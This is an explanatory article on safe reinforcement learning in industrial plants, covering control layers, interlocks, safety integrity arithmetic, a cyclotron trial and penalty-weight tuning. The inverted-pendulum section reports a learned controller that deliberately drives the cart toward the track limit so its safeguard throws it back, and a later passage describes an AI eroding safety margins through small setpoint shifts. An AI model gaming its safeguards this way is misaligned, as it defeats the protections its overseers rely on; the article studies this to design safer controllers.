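# Safe reinforcement learning in industrial plants: penalties, constraints, interlocks and the cost of commissioning

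## How plants are controlled and why learning by trial is difficult there

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by letting it act, scoring the results and making well-scored behaviour more likely. Engineers have tried it on reactors, distillation columns, heating networks and other industrial equipment, mostly in simulation. They hope it will produce controllers that can handle plants too nonlinear or too changeable for conventional tuning. But an RL controller learns partly from its errors, and in a plant with hot, pressurised or fast-moving equipment, an error can wreck a machine or injure people nearby.

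Plants of this kind are cyber-physical systems. The definition on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's page *cyber-physical systems CPS* covers engineered networks of interacting physical and computational components. In a plant, the physical components are vessels, pipes, pumps and motors, and the computational ones are the controllers and the networks that join them. Because these components interact, a software fault may have a physical effect, such as opening a valve.

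### The layers of plant control

The control loop, which NIST describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), is the lowest level of plant control. A sensor measures a property of the process, such as its temperature. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, the setpoint, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve, a switch or a motor, carries out the command. The temperature changes, and the sensor measures it again.

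In most loops the controller is a PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. With *e* for the error (setpoint minus measurement), its output is

*u* = *K*p · *e* + *K*i · ∫*e* dt + *K*d · d*e*/dt

The first term reacts to the present error, the second to the error accumulated so far, and the third to how fast the error is changing. An engineer tunes the three gains *K* for each loop. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, call PID the most widely adopted controller in industry and attribute this to its simplicity, robustness and low cost. However, gains chosen for one operating range work poorly in another, so a plant that ages or changes its behaviour needs frequent retuning.

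These loops run on industrial computers. A programmable logic controller (PLC) stores user-written instructions for logic, timing, counting and PID control, and may run a single machine. A distributed control system (DCS) covers a whole site, such as a refinery or a power station. Its many local controllers each control one part of the process, while a central supervisory controller sends them setpoints and collects their data.

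Supervisory control sets the targets for the control loops below it. It can use fixed rules or model predictive control (MPC). MPC uses a model of the plant to plan several steps ahead, choosing the actions that minimise an objective function within stated limits, and solves the problem again as new measurements arrive. Any new method for supervisory control has to compare well with MPC, which Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, regard as the most established of the advanced methods in process control. They also count its explicit treatment of constraints as a major advantage over RL.

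Operators monitor the plant on screens, where they can change setpoints, adjust controllers or take over by hand. NIST considers human oversight essential in most safety-critical operations.

The protection system sits beside the whole control stack. Its best-known form is the safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, a logic unit and actuators used only to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. It is often fully independent of the ordinary control system, so that a failure in one does not disable the other, although some modern designs let the two communicate. A hardware interlock is a protective device that works independently of the controller and blocks an action or shuts equipment down at a limit. The shutdown or forced safe state it causes is called a trip. A risk calculation for the particular hazard determines how reliable the interlock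 must be.

A trip protects people and equipment, but it is expensive. Many plants run continuously and lose production whenever they stop and restart. NIST notes that their owners often schedule outages days or weeks ahead. An agent might therefore be useless even if all its mistakes ended in trips and nobody was hurt.

### One step of reinforcement learning

In RL, the learning controller is called the agent. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran a heating network at the ETA Research Factory, a test plant of the Technical University of Darmstadt. In this network, two combined heat and power units and a boiler burn gas to heat water, a storage tank absorbs or releases heat, and a second, passive tank evens out differences between supply and demand. The agent repeats its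 control step every 180 seconds.

The controller first receives the measurements: three temperatures from each tank, the heat demand, which units are running and for how long, the factory's operating mode, its electricity demand and the energy prices. These make up the state, or as much of it as the sensors reveal. The controller then chooses an action. Each of the three heat producers can be off or run at one of two setpoints, and the storage tank can discharge, idle or charge, which gives 81 possible combinations. The plant responds, and three minutes later the controller receives a new set of measurements, the next state, along with a reward, a number that scores the step. Here the reward is a weighted sum of the electricity, gas and maintenance costs and penalties for temperature deviations, for switching units on and for running them too briefly.

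Suppose the upper part of the buffer tank is at 68 °C when the target is 70 °C, and the agent starts a second heat and power unit. Over the next three minutes, the unit uses gas, generates some electricity, wears slightly from the start and perhaps warms the tank a little. The reward combines all these effects into one number.

The policy is the rule that maps measurements to actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over the long run. Most methods discount later rewards, multiplying each by a discount factor slightly below one for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99 and three-minute steps, a reward five hours away counts for about 37% of its value, so the agent gains little from storing heat at night for the next afternoon. Lademann and colleagues name the discount factor among the likely reasons why their agent failed to exploit changing electricity prices.

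Training usually proceeds in episodes, which are runs with a defined start and end. The episodes for the heating network lasted seven simulated days, or 3,360 steps, long enough to include the daily and weekly patterns of price and demand. The real network runs continuously, so it has no episodes.

The agent must also explore, trying actions that do not currently look best, because it cannot learn the value of actions it never tries. *An Architecture for Deploying Reinforcement Learning in Industrial Environments* (Schäfer, Kozlica and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example with an agent connected to a real PLC in a hardware-in-the-loop simulation of a sorting plant. The agent had two sensors and four possible actions, and had to use a turntable to send green and blue pieces to opposite ends. The reward was +5 for a piece at the correct station, −1 for a piece at the wrong one, −3 for a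 dropped piece and −5 for a stuck piece.

The agent kept a table with an estimated value for each action in each state. After every step, it moved the value of the action it had just taken 40% of the way towards a new estimate, which was the reward just received plus 0.9 times the best value available in the next state. For example, if an action's value is zero and the action drops the piece, ending the episode with a reward of −3, the value becomes 0 + 0.4 × (−3 − 0) = −1.2, and the agent is less likely to choose that action again in that state. The agent chose one action in ten at random to explore. It found the best policy after 150 episodes, which took 80 minutes.

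The −3 entered the table only because a piece fell, which is an acceptable way to learn when the piece is a coloured block. On the heating network, which involves 480 decisions a day, the same exploration rate would mean 48 random actions daily. The network also has far too many states for such a table, so training needs far more steps than it does for a toy sorter. Bloor and colleagues suggest that this need for data may explain the persistent gap between success in simulation and use in industry.

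### Hard and statistical limits, training and operation

Whether behaviour counts as safe depends first on how strictly a limit must hold. A hard limit, such as the maximum permitted pressure in a vessel, must hold at every moment. A statistical limit must hold on average or with a stated probability. For a limit based on probability, the engineer picks a small number δ and requires the plant to stay inside its permitted region with probability at least 1 − δ at each step. Setting δ to zero makes the limit hard. For a limit based on an average, each violation adds to a separate total, and the expected value of that total must not exceed a set maximum.

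Statistical limits can look stricter than they are. If the permitted probability of a violation, δ, is 0.001 per decision, a controller making 480 decisions a day can still violate the limit about once every two days. Limits on averages can allow worse violations. An average of ten minutes a week above some temperature permits a policy that stays below that temperature for 59 weeks and then overheats the equipment for ten hours.

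Some limits apply to an average rather than to each run. The manufacturer of Darmstadt's heat and power units specifies a minimum *mean* running time of three hours, because wear is gradual and one short run does little harm. The engineers there enforced three hours on every run, which was stricter but simpler to check, by masking the actions that would have broken the rule.

The second question is when the limit must hold. During training, the agent's policy is unfinished and its behaviour is partly random on purpose, whereas in operation it follows the finished policy. An agent that hardly ever breaks a limit in operation may have broken it thousands of times while learning.

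Bloor and colleagues conclude that process plants typically need hard safety both during learning and after installation, whereas standard constrained RL (which states limits as separate budgets) mainly offers statistical safety for the finished policy. This is a specialist judgement, not based on a count of plants, and the running-time example shows that "typically" has exceptions. The judgement is hard to dispute for temperature and pressure limits that guard against explosion or fire. Training in a simulator removes the physical danger from the learning phase, but the policy may fit the simulator better than the plant, and the danger returns if the agent keeps learning after installation.

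The survey defines hard safety for each time step, but the process keeps changing between steps. An agent that acts every three minutes cannot by itself enforce a limit that the process can cross in ten seconds, so a faster layer has to enforce it.

### Moving setpoints or driving actuators

How much damage a bad action can do depends on the agent's position in the control layers. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues distinguish four positions in the control of building heating and cooling, which has much the same layers as a plant. The agent can tune the gains of a PID loop, replace the loop, work with MPC, or choose setpoints and schedules. The equipment is the same in each case, but the agent's authority over it differs, which changes the modelling, the handling of limits and the work of commissioning.

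The main distinction for safety is between supervisory and direct control. A supervisory agent changes setpoints or gains, and conventional control loops drive the actuators. A direct agent drives the actuators itself.

If coolant holds a reactor at 80 °C, a supervisory agent that chooses badly might request 95 °C. Ordinary software can reject a setpoint outside an agreed range before anything moves. If the request passes, the PID loop carries it out as usual, and the operator sees an odd setpoint in its familiar place on the screen. A direct agent could instead close the coolant valve, and the temperature would start to rise at once with no loop underneath to correct it. Its random exploration also moves the valve directly.

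The Darmstadt agent was supervisory. The PLC still sequenced the pumps and valves and regulated temperatures, and it restored the old rule-based control whenever the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank left its permitted range (45 to 85 °C in production mode). This fallback acts only after the temperature has crossed a limit, so it protects the equipment only if the limits are set well short of dangerous temperatures.

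Industry guidance also favours limited roles for AI. *"Reinforcement Learning" Fuels the Rise of Adaptive Controllers* (2026), an article in the engineering trade magazine Electronic Design, says that direct control by an agent is rarely acceptable in safety-critical plants, while an agent that only tunes a PID loop minimises risk and preserves existing safety certifications. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (2025), from the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC, advises caution with any AI that influences control directly, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. Most of the uses it lists for AI on the plant floor are detection, prediction and advice.

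Supervisory control makes the hazard slower and easier to bound, but somebody still has to show that every permitted combination of setpoints is safe. A setpoint inside its own range can still be wrong in combination with the others, and an agent that tunes gains can make a stable loop oscillate. The Darmstadt agent kept switching its storage tank between charging and discharging, which the temperature limits did not prohibit.

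Bloor and colleagues recommend that the agent act at the setpoint layer in well-understood plants, where proven control loops keep the plant stable and the agent pursues economic goals. They see a case for learning the control policy directly from process data in poorly understood plants, although these are also where engineers are least able to predict the effects of a wrong action.

### Commissioning

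Commissioning is all the work between choosing a control task and routine operation. For an RL controller it has roughly these stages:

1. **Definition.** Engineers choose the measurements, actions and reward, and sort the safety limits.
2. **Modelling.** They build a simulator and calibrate it against the plant, or assemble recorded data.
3. **Training and tuning.** The agent trains, the engineers adjust the reward and the algorithm's settings, and the agent trains again.
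4. **Testing.** The policy runs in simulation, then with real control hardware that is not yet in production.
5. **Approval.** The people responsible for the plant decide whether the policy may touch it, and under what conditions.
6. **Advisory stage.** The agent recommends actions and operators decide whether to enter them.
7. **Supervised running.** The agent acts within narrow bounds while operators watch and a conventional controller stands ready to take over.

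Practice varies in the later stages. The workflow in Electronic Design runs from offline training through validation to limited learning on the plant and continuous monitoring, with no separate advisory stage. Approval may also come in several steps, one each time the agent is given more authority. Lademann and colleagues point out that work sometimes continues after handover, because worn equipment, new components or a changed energy tariff may require engineers to adapt the simulator and retrain the agent, usually with a new search for good settings.

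Safety limits affect each of these stages. A technique that saves a week of tuning may require an extra week of modelling or testing, so its effect on one stage is a poor guide to the total time or cost.

Several obstacles still keep most RL controllers out of plants. Ordinary RL does not guarantee that the plant will stay within its limits. Simulators are costly to build and imperfect, and Lademann and colleagues add that a typical plant has fewer sensors than their test factory, so the agent observes only part of the state. Approval is also hard to obtain. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), a proposal for certifying trained policies, attributes this to a lack of deployment criteria, and CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that AI systems may not meet safety certification requirements and may be hard to audit. Operators may also distrust a controller that runs the plant in an unfamiliar way, even when it performs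 well.

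## Sorting the limits: what hardware interlocks must enforce

Commissioning begins with a list of the plant's limits, and engineers have to decide how to enforce each one. They can write a limit into the reward, so that the agent learns to stay clear of it, but this only discourages violations. They can build it into the safety cage, which is all the software around a learned policy that restricts, corrects or replaces its actions. The cage can block a violation if its software and measurements are right. Or they can use a hardware interlock, which should still work when the policy and the cage have both failed.

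The list comes from a hazard analysis, which IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems, requires. The standard's first edition, reprinted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009), requires engineers to describe each hazardous event and its causes, likelihood and consequences during normal operation, start-up, shutdown and maintenance. They must also look for states that are safe individually but dangerous in combination, such as several vessels venting to one flare at once. This check is more important when an agent sets many variables simultaneously.

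### Severity and speed of harm

The first thing to settle is how severe the harm would be if the plant crossed the limit and nothing intervened. The second is how soon the harm would occur. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) gives the standard's measure for this, the process safety time, which runs from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event if the protection does not act. The protection has to detect the failure and complete its action within that time, with allowance for lags such as the slow cooling of a vessel.

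Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis and a member of the US committee on the standard, gives the example of a fired heater, in which liquid flows through tubes in a firebox. If the flow stops, the tubes overheat and can burst, which in some refinery units would release toxic, flammable gas at more than 1,000 psi (about 70 bar). The usual interlock shuts off the fuel when the flow falls too low. But the tubes may survive for minutes, hours or days without flow, so some plants delay the trip and have the ordinary control system turn the burner down to a minimum flame first. If the flow returns, the heater resumes normal operation without a restart.

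An engineer might sort the limits of such a heater like this:

| Limit | Harm if crossed | Time to harm | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet temperature close to target | Product off specification | Minutes to hours | Reward |
| Rate of change of firing | Fatigue of the tubes | Months | Reward, plus a rate limit in the safety cage |
| Minimum flow through the tubes | Burst tube, fire | Minutes to days | Safety cage turns the burner down; interlock cuts the fuel |
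| No fuel without a flame | Explosion | Seconds | Interlock |

Severity takes precedence over speed. A hazard that could kill someone needs an interlock even if it develops slowly, though other layers then have a chance to act first. Moderate harm needs a faster layer if it can occur between two of the agent's decisions.

Many limits belong in more than one layer, at staggered values. For example, the reward might start to penalise temperature at 450 °C, the safety cage block further heating at 470 °C, and the interlock trip at 490 °C. The gaps have to cover measurement error and any further rise in temperature before each layer takes effect.

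### Independence, and why a learned policy earns no credit

An interlock needs its own sensor, logic and actuator. Suppose the heater's agent and its interlock read the same flow transmitter, and the transmitter sticks at a normal reading. The agent keeps firing the heater and the interlock does not trip, so the same fault causes the hazard and disables the protection. The edition reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards therefore bars a device from serving both control and protection if its failure would create the need for a trip, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

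Separate devices can still fail together. In Marszal's example, two flow transmitters have separate connections to the same pipe, but the same dirty fluid may plug both. He also warns against counting a DCS's standby controller as a second layer, because it takes over only if the system detects the fault in the active controller.

Engineers who assess a plant credit each independent layer with the factor by which it reduces the risk. An interlock that works 99 times in 100 gets a factor of 100. The current edition of IEC 61511 caps the factor for an ordinary control system at 10, unless the owner designs and manages the system to the full standard. If a control failure started the event, only one further layer in the control system can count, and it must be separate from whatever failed.

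Under these rules, a learned policy cannot count as protection because it is itself a likely cause of the event. Claiming even a risk reduction factor of 10 also requires a documented function, regular tests and control over changes, whereas a policy's response to a rare emergency is hard to test and may change each time the policy is retrained. It is therefore prudent to give the policy no credit. This is an inference, because the rules for control systems were not written with learned policies in mind, but advice on industrial AI agrees with it. Koelemij (2026) argues in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* that an AI system may optimise a plant but must never be its own protector, and should have no authority to change trip settings or bypass safeguards. CISA and ASD's ACSC doubt that AI is reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions on its own.

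A draft from BSI, the British standards body, may relax this position slightly. It would bring some classes of AI software under the general safety standard, IEC 61508, and in certain cases add requirements from a separate document on AI.

### What one more demand costs

IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in all industries, and IEC 61511 applies its principles to process plants. The 61508 Association expects a third edition of IEC 61508 in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The IEC 61511 set that IEC (2026) sells still contains the 2016 edition with its 2017 amendment.

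Both standards grade protective functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. A demand is an occasion when the process needs the function to act. A household smoke alarm, for example, senses the air all day but may never face a demand (Intertek, 2026). The level depends on the average probability of failure on demand when demands are rare, and can depend on the rate of dangerous failures per hour when they are frequent or continuous.

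| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

With rare demands, and no other layer behind the interlock, the arithmetic is one multiplication:

hazardous events per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand

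If an interlock fails on 1 demand in 100 and the plant places one demand on it every ten years, the result is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 events a year, or one in 1,000 years. One demand in ten years is close to the lowest rate an engineer could claim for a conventional controller, because under the first edition of IEC 61511 engineers may not assume that an ordinary control system has fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or about one in eleven years.

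Now suppose an agent takes over and runs the plant closer to the limit, so that the interlock has to act once a year. The rate of hazardous events becomes 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 per year, or one in 100 years. The interlock's rating is unchanged, but hazardous events are ten times as frequent. To get back to one event in 1,000 years, the owner would need an interlock that fails on only 1 demand in 1,000, which is one level better.

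Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions*, show what such an improvement involves for a valve that must open when pressure builds up in a flare drum, with a mechanical device as a second layer. If demands rise from 2 to 20 a year, the required level rises from SIL 2 to SIL 3. With the same hardware, the interval between tests would have to shrink from 2,439 hours to 244, or about 36 tests a year. They consider very frequent testing unrealistic, partly because it wears out the equipment.

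Above one demand a year, IEC 61511 classes the function as high-demand and rates it differently. The multiplication assumes that routine tests usually reveal a broken interlock before the process needs it. As Marszal explains in another Kenexis podcast, once demands outnumber tests, the plant is more likely to discover the fault when the interlock fails to respond to a demand. The frequency of dangerous failures is then the sounder measure. Lundteigen and colleagues note that the standard permits either measure in high-demand mode without saying how to choose. With either measure, a SIL 2 function in this mode must tolerate one hardware fault, which generally requires duplicate hardware that a low-demand SIL 2 function doesn't need.

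Marszal points out that the one-year line is a simplification because it assumes roughly annual tests. A batch plant that tests an interlock before every batch, ten times a day, could have several demands a year and still find nearly every fault by testing.

If the interlock in the worked example is tested once a year, a fault stays hidden for six months on average, so a 1% chance of being broken implies about one dangerous fault in 50 years. If an agent trips the interlock every week, the plant will almost always need it before the next test can find the fault. The plant then has a hazardous event about once in 50 years, twenty times the original rate. More frequent trips hardly raise that rate, except through wear. Each successful trip also tests the interlock, and Lundteigen and colleagues favour giving such trips some credit, but when a trip reveals a fault, the interlock has already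 failed to protect the plant.

An agent must therefore not rely on interlock trips to keep it within limits during normal operation. This is hard to ensure during exploration, because a learning agent can place more demands on the interlocks in an afternoon than the hazard analysis allowed for in a decade.

### The cyclotron trial

In *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2*, Haj Tahar, Joho and colleagues (2025) trained an agent directly on a cyclotron at the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) in Switzerland. A cyclotron is an accelerator in which protons spiral outwards and gain energy on each turn. Protons that stray from the beam hit the machine and make parts of it radioactive. The agent set 14 values every ten seconds: one for each of twelve small correction coils, the main coil current and the voltage of one accelerating resonator.

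The reward had three parts:

*R* = *R*beam + *P*trim + *P*interlock

The first part of the reward scored the beam, falling from 0 towards −1 as the timing of the protons drifted from its reference or as losses grew. The second subtracted an amount proportional to the average current in the correction coils, to discourage the agent from using them to mask a poor overall setting. The third was a large negative reward whenever an interlock acted. Because the beam term could not fall below −1, a large enough interlock penalty would outweigh any beam improvement that a risky setting might bring in that step.

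These interlocks, which are part of a safety cage in the terms used here, were a software layer that the team added to the machine's standard protection. They acted when the timing signals became invalid, when losses passed a threshold or when the extracted current differed from its nominal value by more than 20%. The software first returned the machine to its last valid setting, with a small random change so that it would not oscillate around the same point. If that failed, it suspended the agent until the beam had been stable for at least 40 seconds.

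The campaign ran for eleven days from 28 April 2025, after a day of set-up tests. The team limited the possible damage by training at 20 microamperes, a hundredth of the 2 milliamperes operators use to set up the machine. Before training, they scanned the two most powerful controls by hand and set the agent's ranges to leave a margin before the interlocks would trip. Each morning operators prepared one of five configurations, which differed in the number of turns the protons made. The agent trained during the day, and on several nights the finished policy ran the machine without further learning.

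| Turns | Starting point | Time to a stable policy | Interlocks in training | Of these, after the policy was stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | Random | 4.0 hours | 21 | 3 |
| 73 | Pretrained on a model of the machine | 2.3 hours | 12 | 0 |
| 74 | Policy from 73 turns | 5.8 hours | 51 | 3 |
| 89 | Random (see below) | 0.9 hours | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | Random | 2.1 hours | 4 | 1 |

The entry for 89 turns follows the paper's text, in which the agent that started from random values did better than a pretrained one. But the paper's results table marks the successful run as pretrained.

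In the first three configurations, the agents triggered 84 interlocks in 18.7 hours of training, about one every 13 minutes. If each had been a demand on a hardware interlock, the agents would have taken that interlock out of low-demand mode within the first half hour. The low beam current and the software layer made this rate tolerable, but a furnace or a reactor usually cannot run at a hundredth of its power while an agent learns.

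The finished policies did much better, running overnight in three of the configurations without triggering an interlock, even though the team occasionally disturbed the settings on purpose. In tests at up to 800 microamperes, the 60-turn policy restored the beam in at most five steps. At the higher currents, the random starting settings sometimes triggered an interlock before the agent could act, so the team narrowed the permitted range and reduced the size of each step.

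The results for commissioning time are less favourable. Operators took 9 to 47 minutes for each configuration change, with 13 interlocks over four changes. Training the agent took hours and started only after operators had set up the machine. Haj Tahar and colleagues caution against a direct comparison because operators have long experience of the machine and the agent was meant to correct drift after setup. They report that reward design, interlock penalties and limits on actions influenced training far more than the algorithm's settings. However, the runs differed in how the agent started, not in how the reward treated interlocks, so they cannot show how many interlocks the penalty prevented or whether it saved any time. The best-documented saving came from briefly overshooting each change in the main coil current, which cut the magnet's settling time from about 60 seconds to 10 and was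 unrelated to safety limits.

### A controller that leaned on its safeguard

An older experiment had no penalty of this kind. Schenke and Bukarov (2024), in *Technical Report on Reinforcement Learning Control on the Lucas-Nülle Inverted Pendulum*, trained an agent on a teaching rig in which a cart with a rod hanging from it moves along a short track. The agent chose the cart's speed 50 times a second and had to swing the rod upright and keep it there.

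The rig shuts down if the cart moves more than 20 centimetres from the centre, and somebody then has to reset it. To let training run unattended, Schenke and Bukarov added a software safeguard that checked three control steps ahead. If the commanded speed would take the cart to the limit, the safeguard drove it back to the centre at full speed. At top speed, the safeguard triggered about 17 centimetres from the centre. A second rule stopped the cart whenever the rod was spinning too fast.

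All ten agents learned to swing the rod up within 30 minutes of training, and nine could hold it there. But a recording of one of them shows the cart heading for the end of the track about a second after the start. The safeguard then drives the cart back at full speed, which helps swing the rod up. Schenke and Bukarov conclude that this controller could not be expected to work without its safeguard.

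The training did not discourage this, because the reward covered excessive speed commands, the angle and spin of the rod and the position of the cart, but not the safeguard's activation. The agent learned from the rig's behaviour with the safeguard included. When the cart neared the end of the track, it shot back to the middle, which was useful, so the agent learned to cause it. Schenke and Bukarov propose a reward that penalises each activation.

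The evidence comes from one recorded controller on a classroom device with a software safeguard, but the same thing could happen in a plant. If a trip cools an overheated vessel quickly and the agent receives no penalty for it, the agent may score best by running hot until the trip. The damage would be worse in a plant, because every use of the interlock counts as a demand.

### Why interlocks are not enough on their own

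No amount of training can replace interlocks for severe hazards. They already guard against the worst events, they are in place before the agent arrives, and engineers know how to rate them. But a plant with good interlocks still needs other ways to handle limits, because an interlock's rating holds only while demands on it stay as rare as the hazard analysis assumed. The interlock cannot keep them rare, so the reward and the safety cage have to.

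Trips also interrupt production, and a restart can be slow. After a fired heater shuts down, operators must purge the firebox and follow a lighting sequence, and Marszal notes that the interruption can spoil product or force the restart of a reactor or distillation column downstream. The specification of a safety instrumented system therefore has to state a maximum rate of spurious trips. Each shutdown also puts hot equipment through a cycle of cooling and reheating, and operates the same valves that Lundteigen and colleagues worry will wear out from testing.

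Finally, interlocks miss damage that builds up below their thresholds. During the first overnight run on the cyclotron, at 74 turns, beam losses rose slowly for hours and no interlock acted. Half an hour of retraining the next day brought them back almost to zero. On later nights, the team raised the reward the agent had to reach before it could treat the beam as tuned, and losses stayed low, although those runs also used different configurations. Koelemij describes a similar danger in process plants, where a compromised AI system could shift setpoints or delay maintenance in small, plausible steps that together use up the safety margin without causing a trip. Some limits, such as the minimum mean running time of Darmstadt's heat and power units, have no single threshold at which an ordinary interlock could act.

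The safety specification must record the sources of demand that the hazard analysis assumes for each protective function and how often they occur. Engineers can count the trips and near-trips an agent causes in simulation and supervised running, and compare their frequency with the assumed rate. If the agent exceeds that rate, they have to change its limits or redo the analysis before the plant continues running.

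## Putting limits into the reward: hand-tuned penalties and how they fail

The usual first attempt to keep an agent within a limit is to lower its reward whenever the plant crosses it. The engineer picks a penalty weight, *w*, and the agent maximises

reward = performance − *w* × violation

Performance covers what the owner wants from the plant, such as output or low energy use. The violation is zero while the plant is within the limit. Beyond the limit, the engineer can set the violation to the size of the excess (a linear penalty) or to 1 for every step outside (a flat penalty). If there are several limits, each adds its own violation term, usually with its own weight.

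### A worked example

Suppose an agent chooses a reactor's temperature setpoint, *x* degrees above 80 °C, up to a maximum *x* of 20. Each degree earns an extra 10 euros an hour. The limit is 90 °C, and the temperature varies uniformly by up to 2 degrees either side of the setpoint. The penalty is linear, at *w* euros an hour for each degree above the limit.

With a setpoint of 88 °C or less, the reactor never exceeds the limit. Between 88 and 92 °C, it spends a share (*x* − 8)/4 of the time above the limit, and the excess, averaged over all hours, is (*x* − 8)²/8 degrees. The average reward per hour is therefore

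10*x* − *w*(*x* − 8)²/8

Raising the setpoint by a small amount earns 10 euros per degree and adds *w*(*x* − 8)/4 euros per degree in penalties. The two balance at

*x* = 8 + 40/*w*

and at this setpoint the reactor is above the limit for a share 10/*w* of the time.

| Penalty weight | Best setpoint | Highest temperature | Earnings per hour, before penalty | Time above limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
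| 20 | 90.0 °C | 92.0 °C | €100.00 | 50% |
| 100 | 88.4 °C | 90.4 °C | €84.00 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 88.04 °C | 90.04 °C | €80.40 | 1% |

The formula holds for weights of at least 10. Below 10, each extra degree always adds more reward than the penalty removes, so the agent runs the reactor at the maximum of 100 °C. The setpoint changes abruptly around this threshold, from 91.6 °C at a weight of 11 to 100 °C at a weight of 9.

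Suppose the product price doubles, so each degree earns 20 euros. With a weight of 100, the retrained agent moves the setpoint to 88.8 °C and spends 20% of the time above the limit. The engineer has to double the weight to get back to 10%. A weight of 15, which used to keep the setpoint at 90.7 °C, now lets it rise to 100 °C.

### Why a good weight is hard to find and keep

A specification might allow the reactor to be above 90 °C for 1% of the time, but it will not give the price in euros per degree-hour that the agent needs. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) makes the same criticism of deep learning in general, that a weight sets the rate of exchange between performance and the requirement, not the level of the requirement. Engineers often rescale rewards and measurements to similar ranges, and then the weight is no longer in euros.

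The weight also depends on how the engineer measures a violation. If the software records pressure in kilopascals instead of bar, every violation is 100 times larger and the weight must be 100 times smaller. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) reports an experiment in which assigning a lower cost to unsafe states required a larger weight to get similar results.

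A flat penalty may have no suitable weight. If the agent in the example pays *w* euros for each hour above the limit, however large the excess, it runs at 100 °C for any weight below 120 and at 88 °C for any weight above 120. No weight produces a policy that spends 10% of its time above the limit, although such policies exist. Ramirez and colleagues prove the same for a small problem with one variable, where every weight leads to a policy that either breaks the requirement or meets it so cautiously that performance suffers. Their criticism covers requirements with a stated budget, like this one. They exempt classical penalty methods, which penalise only the amount by which a quantity exceeds its permitted level.

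The effect of a penalty also depends on noise. If the temperature in the example starts to vary by 4 degrees instead of 2, a policy trained with a weight of 100 is above the limit 30% of the time instead of 10%. Retraining with the same weight brings this back to 10%, but the peak is 90.8 °C instead of 90.4 °C because the excursions are larger.

A penalty weight that suits one plant may not suit another. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, tested this on simulated buildings whose heating and cooling had to keep each room within a comfort band. They used model predictive control (MPC), with the same model and solver throughout, so that the results would not depend on how well an agent learned. One version treated the band as a strict constraint, and the others applied a weighted penalty for leaving it.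 They scored each version on a combination of comfort, energy cost and carbon emissions.

On the 30 training scenarios, the best penalty weight was 10,000, which scored 0.2% better than the strict constraint. The same weight scored 3.9% worse on 48 unseen buildings and 11.6% worse in Phoenix. A weight of 3,000 scored 7.5% worse in training and 379% worse on the unseen buildings. Chen and colleagues explain this by the shadow price, which is how much the best achievable result worsens when a requirement is tightened by one unit. If the weight is below the shadow price, violating the requirement improves the score, and the shadow price varied with the building and the climate. In the reactor example without temperature variation, the shadow price is 10 euros per degree-hour, and any weight above 10 holds the setpoint at exactly 90 °C.

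Penalty weights are harder to tune when there are several limits, because the weights interact. Raising the weight on reactor temperature may lead the agent to overload the coolant pump, and raising the weight on pump load may then bring the temperature violations back. The engineer has to choose the weights jointly, and trying every combination of seven values for each of three weights would take 343 training runs.

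Finally, a penalty gives no protection while the agent learns, because it takes effect only after a violation. A larger weight may make the agent learn faster from each violation, but it cannot prevent the first one.

### Why a very large weight is no solution

An engineer might choose a very large weight to avoid the danger of a low one. How large it must be to reproduce a strict constraint depends on the penalty's shape. According to *CSPO* (2026), a penalty that grows smoothly from the limit, such as the square of the excess, generally does so only as the weight goes to infinity. Some penalties with a sharp corner at the limit can do so at a finite weight.

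The linear penalty has such a corner, so a weight just above 10 is enough in the reactor example when the temperature does not vary. When noise makes the temperature vary, the linear penalty averages to *w*(*x* − 8)²/8. This is a smooth quadratic with no corner, so no finite weight brings the time above the limit to zero.

Large weights also interfere with learning, because rare, huge penalties make the algorithm's estimates of how to improve the policy erratic. *CSPO* lists both this and overly cautious policies as drawbacks of large weights. An agent that has received a very large penalty near a limit may stay far from it, even when operating closer to it would be safe and more productive.

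Even a weight that is large enough in theory can fail in training. Chen and colleagues also trained agents on the buildings, one group with a fixed comfort penalty almost four times the estimated shadow price. These agents' average comfort loss fell after the first 50,000 steps, but by 3 million steps it had risen back to about the same level. The researchers suspect that the reward was too coarse, since all rooms shared one reward per step and each room's violation therefore had little influence on it.

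### The tuning loop and its logs

Engineers usually find a weight by trial and error:

1. Choose a starting weight, often one that makes a typical violation cost about as much as a step normally earns.
2. Train the agent, preferably several times from different random starts.
3. Run the finished policy without exploration and record performance and violations separately.
4. Raise the weight if there are too many violations, or lower it if the policy is too cautious, and train again.
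5. Test the chosen policy against disturbances that did not occur in training.

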